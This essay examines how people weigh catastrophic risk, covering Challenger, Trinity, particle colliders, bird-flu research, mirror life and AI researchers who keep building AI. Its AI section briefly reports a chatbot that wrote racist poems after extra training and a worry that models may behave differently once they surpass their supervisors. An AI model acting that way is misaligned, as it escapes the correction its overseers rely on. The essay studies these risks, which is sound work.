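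The first dose alone more than tripled cortisol compared with the placebo, but had no significant effect on risk-taking. Other studies of short exposure have had mixed results. In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that cortisol made people take more financial risks. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a review of drug experiments, reports that people chose riskier gambles after 40 mg of hydrocortisone, showed no change after 20 mg, and were less risk-seeking after 10 mg. The dose might matter, but these studies also used different tasks.

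Kandasamy's result goes against the idea that stress makes people reckless. But it comes from one small study, which gave volunteers a stress hormone in a pill rather than putting them under stress. They weren't facing a falling market, as a worried trader would be, and their heart rates didn't change.

The result would also be hard to apply to a dangerous project, because a cautious person can worry about different risks. If months of stress made a manager more risk-averse, she might delay a rocket launch because it could kill the crew, or approve it because her company could lose its main contract if the launch were late.

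### The hot-cold empathy gap

Stress could also make people bad at predicting their own behavior. The economist George Loewenstein uses the term *hot-cold empathy gap* for people's failure, when calm, to foresee what they will want when they are hungry, frightened, angry or in pain. Someone who has just eaten lunch finds it easy to plan a small dinner. The gap also works in the other direction, so a hungry shopper buys more than she will want the next day.

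People answer surveys when they are calm. An engineer at her desk may sincerely say that she would stop a dangerous test, without imagining how it would feel to do so in front of a room of angry colleagues. The AI researchers who said they would resign over autonomous weapons were making the same kind of prediction.

The theory gives a reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't show which way they are wrong. The engineer may underestimate either her wish to please her colleagues or her fear when the test is about to start. In the Cambridge shock experiment, people kept more money the more realistic the situation was, so any feeling they failed to foresee was probably temptation rather than sympathy.

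Parslow and Rose compared stressed students with unstressed ones, which doesn't show whether the students could have predicted their own choices under stress. A direct test would ask calm people what they will choose under stress, then stress them and compare their choices with their predictions.

No study appears to have tested how stress affects researchers' decisions about catastrophic risk. Participants in the laboratory studies were mostly students and other volunteers playing for small sums. Evidence on how experts under pressure make decisions that could kill people has to come from real cases, where nobody controlled the conditions.

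### The night before Challenger

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stopped hot gas from escaping through the rockets' joints. Cold stiffens rubber, so the O-rings might seal too slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C), soot had got past some of them. The forecast for this launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

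The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reconstructs what happened that evening, in Florida time:

1. At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA on a conference call. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the seals below 53°F.
2. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.
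3. At about 10:30 Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt that nobody was listening.
4. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then settled the matter without polling the engineers.
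5. At about 11:00 Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

### What changed the managers' minds?

Acute stress is not an obvious explanation. Nobody measured stress during the discussion. Lund and Mason both remembered it as rational and unemotional, though they had good reason to describe it that way after a fatal accident. The engineers were under at least as much strain, and Boisjoly and Thompson didn't change their minds.

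The deadline mattered more because the engineers lacked evidence, and no one could produce it overnight. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said he had been trying to get better data since October. The problem wasn't a lack of time to think. Thiokol had reached its first recommendation under the same deadline, and NASA had already postponed the launch once that day because of wind.

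Missing evidence usually counted against a launch. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening the company was trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. It couldn't prove that. Suppose everyone on the call had agreed that there was a 10% chance of disaster. They would have cancelled the launch under the usual rule and gone ahead under the reversed one, because nobody could show either that it was safe or that it would fail. A survey of their risk estimates alone would have missed this difference.

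Incentives probably explain why the rule changed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The managers' reversal is consistent with this explanation, because they had the same data and deadline as the engineers but were also responsible for the company's relationship with NASA. Lund, who was both an engineer and a manager, changed sides when Mason asked him to think as a manager. One case can't prove that the contract was decisive, and the commission judged the decision knowing its outcome.

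Laboratory stress research doesn't help much with understanding a case like Thiokol's. Students in these experiments may have to give a humiliating speech or hold a hand in cold water, but they have no customer to please and usually no deadline. Parslow and Rose even made participants wait a second between choices, to reduce careless mistakes. The wartime pressure before the first atomic bomb test and the competition between AI companies are also more like Thiokol's situation than like these experiments.

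### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that people at NASA gave estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more was about one in a million.

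Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The split wasn't simply between engineers and managers, since the manufacturer's own engineers were far more confident than NASA's.

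Some of the numbers came from an improvised survey at Marshall. Feynman (1987) asked three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all estimated about one in 200. Lovingood wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then 100% "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was one in 100,000.

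Lovingood had been one of the more cautious managers on the evening before the launch. According to the commission's chronology, he phoned his superior at about 6:30 p.m. to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and he suggested warning a more senior official. This doesn't contradict his estimate, which was for the engines, because his warning was about the boosters. But anyone who knew only his estimate would probably have guessed wrong about what he did that evening.

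Feynman suggested two explanations for management's low risk estimate. NASA may have given it to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or its managers may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### How a schedule can move a threshold

Feynman thought the launch schedule also weakened NASA's safety rules. When engineers couldn't meet a strict standard in time, people found reasonable-sounding arguments for changing it so the shuttle could still fly.

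His clearest example is the turbine blades in the main engines. US aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, and NASA seems to have followed their rule at first, which required test engines to run without failure for twice the running time being approved. Then cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so the rule would have set the limit at about 690 seconds. NASA instead set it at 1,375 seconds. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

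These changes didn't require anyone involved to decide to accept more danger. They changed the meaning of "failure", so NASA's managers could honestly have reported the same acceptance threshold in a survey before and after.

Schedule pressure doesn't always have this effect. Feynman found no such decline in standards in the shuttle's flight software, although it had to be ready for the same launches. A separate group of testers looked for faults as a dissatisfied customer would, and treated any error as very serious.

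### Disasters that almost happened

Each successful flight with damaged O-rings also made the next one seem safer. Hot gas had eroded one seal a third of the way through. Officials said they had a safety factor of three because tests showed that a seal could lose three times as much and still work. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. The damage was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so a successful flight gave little assurance that the next would be safe.

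In experiments reported in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to read about a space mission and rate the manager in charge. The mission had succeeded, failed, or been a *near miss*, meaning that luck helped to prevent a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed, although the near-miss manager may have made the same mistakes as the one who failed.

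In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course for a mission. They all saw information about the chance of failure, and some also learned about earlier near misses. Those who did felt the danger was smaller and chose the riskier course more often. Participants weren't put under stress or offered a contract, so near misses can encourage risk-taking without either.

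It can be reasonable to feel a little safer after a near miss. Suppose an engineer thinks a damaged seal has either a 1% or a 20% chance of failing on each flight, and considers the two equally likely. Her estimate for the next flight is 10.5%. Five flights with damaged seals and no disaster are more likely if the true figure is 1%, so they should lower her estimate, but only to about 6%. Her estimate should already have risen when she learned that seals were getting damaged.

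Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people respond to near misses with hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost had. The soot in Challenger's earlier boosters could be seen either way. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules, while Boisjoly passed around photographs of the soot.

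## What did scientists do when their own research seemed to carry a catastrophic risk?

A few scientists have had to decide whether to continue research that they or others feared could kill millions of people, or everyone. The best-known cases are the first atomic bomb test, two particle colliders, experiments that made bird flu more contagious, and plans to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. The physicists went ahead, the flu researchers stopped for a year and then resumed, and the mirror-life researchers gave up their plans long before anyone could have built the bacteria.

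Decisions like these should be better evidence than survey answers of how much risk scientists will accept, but only if the scientists who went ahead believed there was a risk.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, was more interested in a bigger weapon that would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. Teller asked what that heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause more, one bomb might burn the whole atmosphere.

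Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, while Hans Bethe started calculating whether it could. In a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Robert Serber, who was also in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, called it "a question only for a few hours" in *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992).

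Compton's reported limit on acceptable risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

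If Buck was right, Compton is a rare example of a scientist who set a limit on the extinction risk he would accept and then acted on it. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. It was three billion times the yearly limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that Kent later proposed.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. One is that sources disagree about the number. Horgan gives the calculated chance as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, while the historian James Hershberg gives three in ten million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Hershberg also says the scientists calculated the odds first and then decided they were acceptable, rather than setting a limit beforehand, in which case the limit wouldn't have constrained them.

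Accounts of Oppenheimer's conversation with Compton also conflict. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes Oppenheimer travelling to see Compton at a lake in Michigan in July 1943, a year after Bethe thought he had settled the matter. Serber remembered Oppenheimer mentioning it to Compton on the telephone. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations, which would explain why Compton remained afraid.

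Nautilus also points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. In the memoir, Compton's condition for building the bomb was a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. He required proof of safety and gave no numerical threshold. Compton or Buck probably reconstructed the three-in-a-million figure later, though Compton could have had a figure in mind that he left out of the memoir.

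### Why the fire would go out

The detailed calculation is in a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The surviving version dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, but the wartime argument was similar. A nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and the heated region loses energy mainly through its electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons, and the nuclei keep passing energy to the electrons. An electron gives off radiation whenever it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and the region cools.

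Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that made disaster look more likely. They supposed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful of the likely reactions. Even then, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains.

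No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the safety factor was only 1.6. The particles released by fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a much smaller fireball and lose their energy in the cold air outside. Heating a ball of air with a 57-metre radius to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, at most 1% would. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

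Bethe (1946) made a simpler comparison with the stars. The air around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even there, the most important nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which is far too slow for an explosion. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved design.

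### "Not a matter of probabilities"

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived Buck's figure of three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inside Science quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If the air always loses energy faster than it gains it, no bomb will ignite it. A probability would make sense only if ignition depended on chance. The Los Alamos report gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, not a probability, so it can't be compared with the limit in Buck's story.

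Bethe was right that the air would not ignite, but a physicist deciding whether to attend the test also had to consider the chance that the calculation was wrong. Emilio Segrè, a future Nobel laureate, asked his colleagues whether they were sure. They said they were, but he later told an interviewer that "they can always make a slip", and that he couldn't say he had calmed down. The 1946 report also expressed less certainty than Bethe later did. It mentioned a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and asked for further work. Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

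Segrè's worry was reasonable. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a fusion bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in it would hardly react. Their colleagues' calculation about the air has held up much better. Physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later calculated that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb with the force of 20 trillion tons of TNT.

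Members of the secret project decided to go ahead without asking the public. Serber complained that the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had got into a document sent to Washington, and that officials kept sending it back to be answered again. On 16 July 1945, before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether this would happen. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

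Bethe said that the idea of igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind at the Trinity test, so his going ahead is not evidence of how much extinction risk he would have accepted. Segrè is a better example of someone carrying on despite a doubt, but the test would have taken place without him, so his taking part added almost no risk.

### The colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In a letter published in *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply, but mentioned another speculative danger, the *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei don't have. If strangelets exist and have exactly the wrong properties,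 one could convert every nucleus it touched until the whole Earth was strange matter.

After some alarming newspaper stories, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They were Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wit Busza, who led one of RHIC's experiments. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz did their own calculation. Neither group said in advance how small a risk would be acceptable.

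The Brookhaven group thought theory alone showed that a catastrophe was not credible. Both groups also used evidence from *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. For example, they have hit the Moon all that time without destroying it. If cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 collider runs without a disaster, the chance of disaster in the next run is probably no more than about one in 100,000.

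The comparison with the Moon is imperfect because a strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. The CERN group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the strangelets from these collisions would be slow, and stars would sweep them up and explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The group concluded that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was less than two in 100 million.

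That sounds tiny, but Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The Brookhaven group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, gave

10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60,000 expected deaths.

The CERN bound allows for 120 expected deaths before future lives are counted, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that it expected to kill that many bystanders. Counting the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's stricter calculation raises the figure to two billion. Spread over ten years of running, the bound is still two million times Kent's yearly risk limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

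These figures are upper bounds, so the evidence from space is compatible with anywhere from zero to 120 expected deaths. Kent knew this, and acknowledged that the Brookhaven group relied mainly on theory. He objected to physicists who presented the bounds as reassuring in themselves. He was right to object, because showing that an experiment is safe enough requires saying how safe it needs to be, and the reviewers had not done that.

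RHIC started running in 2000. CERN reviewed the safety of its more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in 2003 and again in 2008. In the 2008 review, John Ellis and four colleagues estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes across the visible universe. A bound of one in 10³¹ would satisfy even Kent's strictest limit. One of those colleagues, Michelangelo Mangano, also worked with Steven Giddings on the problem of slow-moving products, in this case tiny black holes. They looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole and have survived far longer than such a black hole would take to destroy them.

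But nobody should believe that the total risk is one in 10³¹, because the argument itself might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote this out in 2010:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a billion, so lowering the first half from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³¹ makes no practical difference. The same formula applies to Segrè's slip. Several independent arguments for safety can reduce the total risk further, so it helps to have theory, the Moon and neutron stars all support the same conclusion.

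A committee of outside physicists endorsed CERN's 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider. Opponents filed cases in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights but failed to stop the collider, which CERN switched on that September.

### Bird flu in ferrets

By early 2012, doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human infections with H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of those patients had died, but the virus rarely spread from one person to another. Two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and which mutations health authorities should watch for. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it repeatedly between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put an altered H5N1 gene into the virus that caused the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2011, both teams had versions that spread through the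 air between ferrets.

So the viruses existed before the public argument began, and the first decision was whether to publish the recipes. This fell to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had earlier drawn up the list of seven worrying types of experiment that the AAAS survey used. Its advice wasn't binding on the journals. What happened next took about six months:

1. In December 2011 the board recommended unanimously that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.
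2. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in research on making H5N1 more transmissible.
3. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu experts, came out in favour of publishing in full after a delay.
4. At the end of March the board looked at revised papers and reversed itself. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.
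5. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had new information when it reversed its decision. Fouchier made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and supporters of publication gave examples of how the mutations could help people monitor the virus in the wild. Officials also hadn't found a workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, which made publishing without those details less attractive. Some board members therefore had a different estimate of the risks and benefits, and different options, than in December, so their change of mind doesn't show that they had become willing to accept more risk. Six members saw the same new information and still voted against Fouchier's paper. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been set up to produce the result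 it did.

The researchers extended their 60-day pause to a year. In January 2013 they ended it in countries that had settled their safety rules, while researchers with American funding waited for new guidelines. They had said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and let governments review their policies, but they had not said what level of risk would be low enough to start again.

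The two sides later estimated the risk, and their estimates differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed the experiments, estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. Fouchier replied in 2015 that in his laboratory even an accidental infection should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of high-security laboratories in general. Fouchier multiplied together the effects of his own precautions, such as special cabinets, vaccination and antiviral drugs. That method is accurate only if the precautions don't tend to fail together, and such a low estimate suggests that he left something out.

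The US government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and allowed funding again in December 2017 under a new review process. By then funders had taken over much of the decision from the scientists.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

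*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a 2019 workshop of biologists who wanted to make mirror microbes, which they hoped would produce new drugs and teach them about the origin of life. They recommended that the US National Science Foundation pay several groups to begin preliminary work. One enthusiast was John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California.

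In December 2024 Glass and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had also worked towards a mirror cell, were among 38 scientists who argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that mirror bacteria might then multiply even though few natural nutrients would suit them. They could cause infections that people, animals and plants would barely resist.

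The group argued that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, as did the condition Compton described in his memoir and the rule Thiokol usually followed before a shuttle launch. The group did not give a probability of disaster or an acceptable limit.

A document on the National Academies' website suggests that the body might make antibodies against mirror proteins, but notes that nobody has done the experiments. The danger could therefore be smaller than the group fears. Researchers could test the antibody response with mirror proteins, without building a mirror cell.

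Since then, the debate has mostly been about where research should stop. Mirror molecules can't reproduce, and BBC Science Focus reports that they seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke fewer immune reactions, which could make them good drugs. But other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and the worry is that somebody will combine the two techniques to make a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that the biochemist Ting Zhu discussed in *Nature* in September 2025 whether research on mirror molecules should stop too. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, is a particularly hard case because it could make mirror drugs much cheaper but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

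Almost a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reports a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, in 2026 the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board called for clear red lines before mirror life becomes feasible, and policy organisations in China and the US jointly called for national and international safeguards. Several philanthropic funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror organisms. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the US government to start work now on laws and treaties, because these take a long time. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), confirm that mirror cells do not yet exist.

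Mirror bacteria are the clearest of the four cases in which scientists gave up their own research because of a catastrophic risk. Stopping was relatively easy because the scientists who issued the warning believed that nobody was still actively trying to make the bacteria, so they were not letting a rival finish first. It is unknown whether scientists would still hold back if a laboratory were close to succeeding. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

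### Why some work stopped

| Case | What was said to be acceptable | Who assessed the risk | Who decided | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Proof of safety, in Compton's memoir; three in a million, in Buck's article | Physicists on the bomb project | The project's leaders | Tested the bomb |
| Colliders | No limit set in advance | Physicists, some of them working for the laboratories | The laboratories | Ran the machines |
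| H5N1 | No limit set | The advisory board, and later scientists on both sides | Researchers, journals and funders | Paused for a year, published in full, resumed |
| Mirror life | Nothing without compelling evidence of safety | Biologists, including some who had worked towards it | Researchers and funders | Gave up on mirror cells, kept working on molecules |

The size of the possible disaster doesn't explain the pattern. The two worst outcomes of the four would have been burning the atmosphere and creating a strangelet, and the physicists went ahead in both cases.

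A better explanation is that close examination settled the physicists' fears but not the biologists'. Bethe needed a few hours to convince his colleagues that the air wouldn't burn, and the collider physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions. Biologists had no equation for the chance that a laboratory worker catches a virus, and no natural mirror bacterium has ever existed for them to study. Some of the people who had wanted to build mirror life became more worried after looking at it in detail.

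How much researchers stood to lose by stopping probably mattered as well. The bomb project's leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and CERN had spent billions on a machine that was ready to run. Mirror-cell researchers could give up a distant goal and keep most of the medical benefits by working on mirror molecules instead. The flu researchers were in between, and they paused their work and then resumed it. Experts still disagreed about the danger, but this was the flu researchers' main line of work, and they argued that H5N1 might acquire the same mutations in the wild anyway.

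With only four cases, we can't separate these explanations. In the mirror life case, the danger was unresolved, and the scientists had little to lose by stopping and no known rival. The cases are also famous. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea, as 69 of the biologists in the AAAS survey said they had, left no public dispute to compare.

None of the four cases reliably shows how much catastrophic risk scientists will accept. Those who went ahead mostly believed the risk was negligible, and their critics mostly disputed that estimate. Fouchier and Lipsitch might have had the same acceptance threshold and still disagreed about the experiments. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and keeps building AI is in a different position, because none of the leading scientists in these cases publicly gave a risk anywhere near that high for work they continued.

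## Why do researchers who think AI could cause extinction keep building it?

Jacob Coxon, who trained new AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he expected readers to ask why they were still building it. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his answer. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

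Most of the physicists who tested the atomic bomb thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was negligible, whereas Coxon was describing people who think the danger from AI is real and keep building it. They give several reasons, which we can test even if we can't see their motives.

### The benefits are worth it

AI might cure diseases and make everyone rich. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of extinction at about one half, expects that a superintelligence that shares human goals would solve ageing. The planner in Jones's model would accept a sizeable risk of extinction for such a benefit.

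But Jones's planner chooses between AI and no AI, while researchers could also build it later. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose about 60 million lives. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, even without counting future generations. To reject the delay on these grounds, someone who puts the risk at 10%, largely because nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, would have to think that an extra year of work on the problem would remove less than about a fourteenth of that risk.

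Irving also doubts that a delay would do much harm in the short run. In a podcast interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, he said that people had barely begun to learn what existing models can do, so the economy would keep growing for years even if companies stopped training new ones. He conceded that stronger models would do more.

The benefits are therefore a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, but a weak reason to build it as fast as possible. A researcher could answer that a year's delay at her company would achieve nothing because its rivals would use the year to catch up, but that argument is about competition, not the benefits of AI.

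### Safety work needs the newest models

Down To Earth compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. On this view, somebody has to build dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe, and people who want to study those systems should work where the systems are. Carlsmith argued, with some uncertainty, that a job at Anthropic might be his best chance to reduce the risk. Even the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who has called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies, accepts that they have far more information and resources inside those companies (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026).

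Irving did safety research at both companies before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and then co-founding a non-profit, Resolution. He thinks the companies' methods could work, but he worries that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and that models may behave differently once they surpass the people supervising them. He described a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. What researchers learn by building a stronger model may therefore not apply to the next one.

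He also thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or non-profits. The companies already employ a lot of them, so one more adds little, while governments have few. He said it would probably be bad if they all left at once, but each researcher decides only for themselves.

The access argument also applies only to safety researchers, who are a minority of AI researchers. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. That figure counts papers, not staff or money, and companies keep much of their research private, so the share inside the leading labs could be quite different. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, but he doesn't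 give a figure. Coxon's job was training new models, and the need for access to do safety work is a weak reason to do that job.

### Someone else would build it anyway

Many of Benton's former colleagues felt trapped between continuing work that might do enormous harm and leaving it to less conscientious people.

We can put rough numbers on the first half of this. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 researchers share responsibility for that risk equally. Each one's share is

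10% ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 percentage points,

or one in 100,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 83,000 expected deaths per researcher. Kent's higher figure for a whole collider was 60,000.

If a researcher leaves and others replace 95% of her work, her leaving removes only the other 5% of her share. That is about 4,000 expected deaths. The result depends heavily on how completely they replace her:

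| Share of her work that others replace | Risk removed by leaving | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 41,500 |
| 95% | 1 in 2 million | 4,150 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 million | 83 |

"They would just replace me" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Even a tiny fraction of a 10% risk to eight billion people is many expected deaths, so the number a researcher adds by staying is alarming unless a replacement would do almost exactly the same work.

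I wouldn't put much weight on any particular row, though, because they all assume equal shares, and marginal risks don't have to add up to the total. Suppose AI progress is limited by computer chips, and 5,000 researchers could make progress as fast as 10,000. Then each of the 10,000 could truthfully say that leaving wouldn't change the risk, even though together they would be producing the whole 10%.

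Researchers also differ greatly in influence. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and political leaders, could slow the race if they agreed to. If one of them could cut the risk by one percentage point, that would avoid 83 million expected deaths, a thousand times an engineer's equal share. Someone who maintains the office software has much less than an equal share.

Where the replacement comes from also matters. A company that hires an engineer from a rival fills its own vacancy but creates one at the rival. If companies hire only from each other, the industry is still one engineer short.

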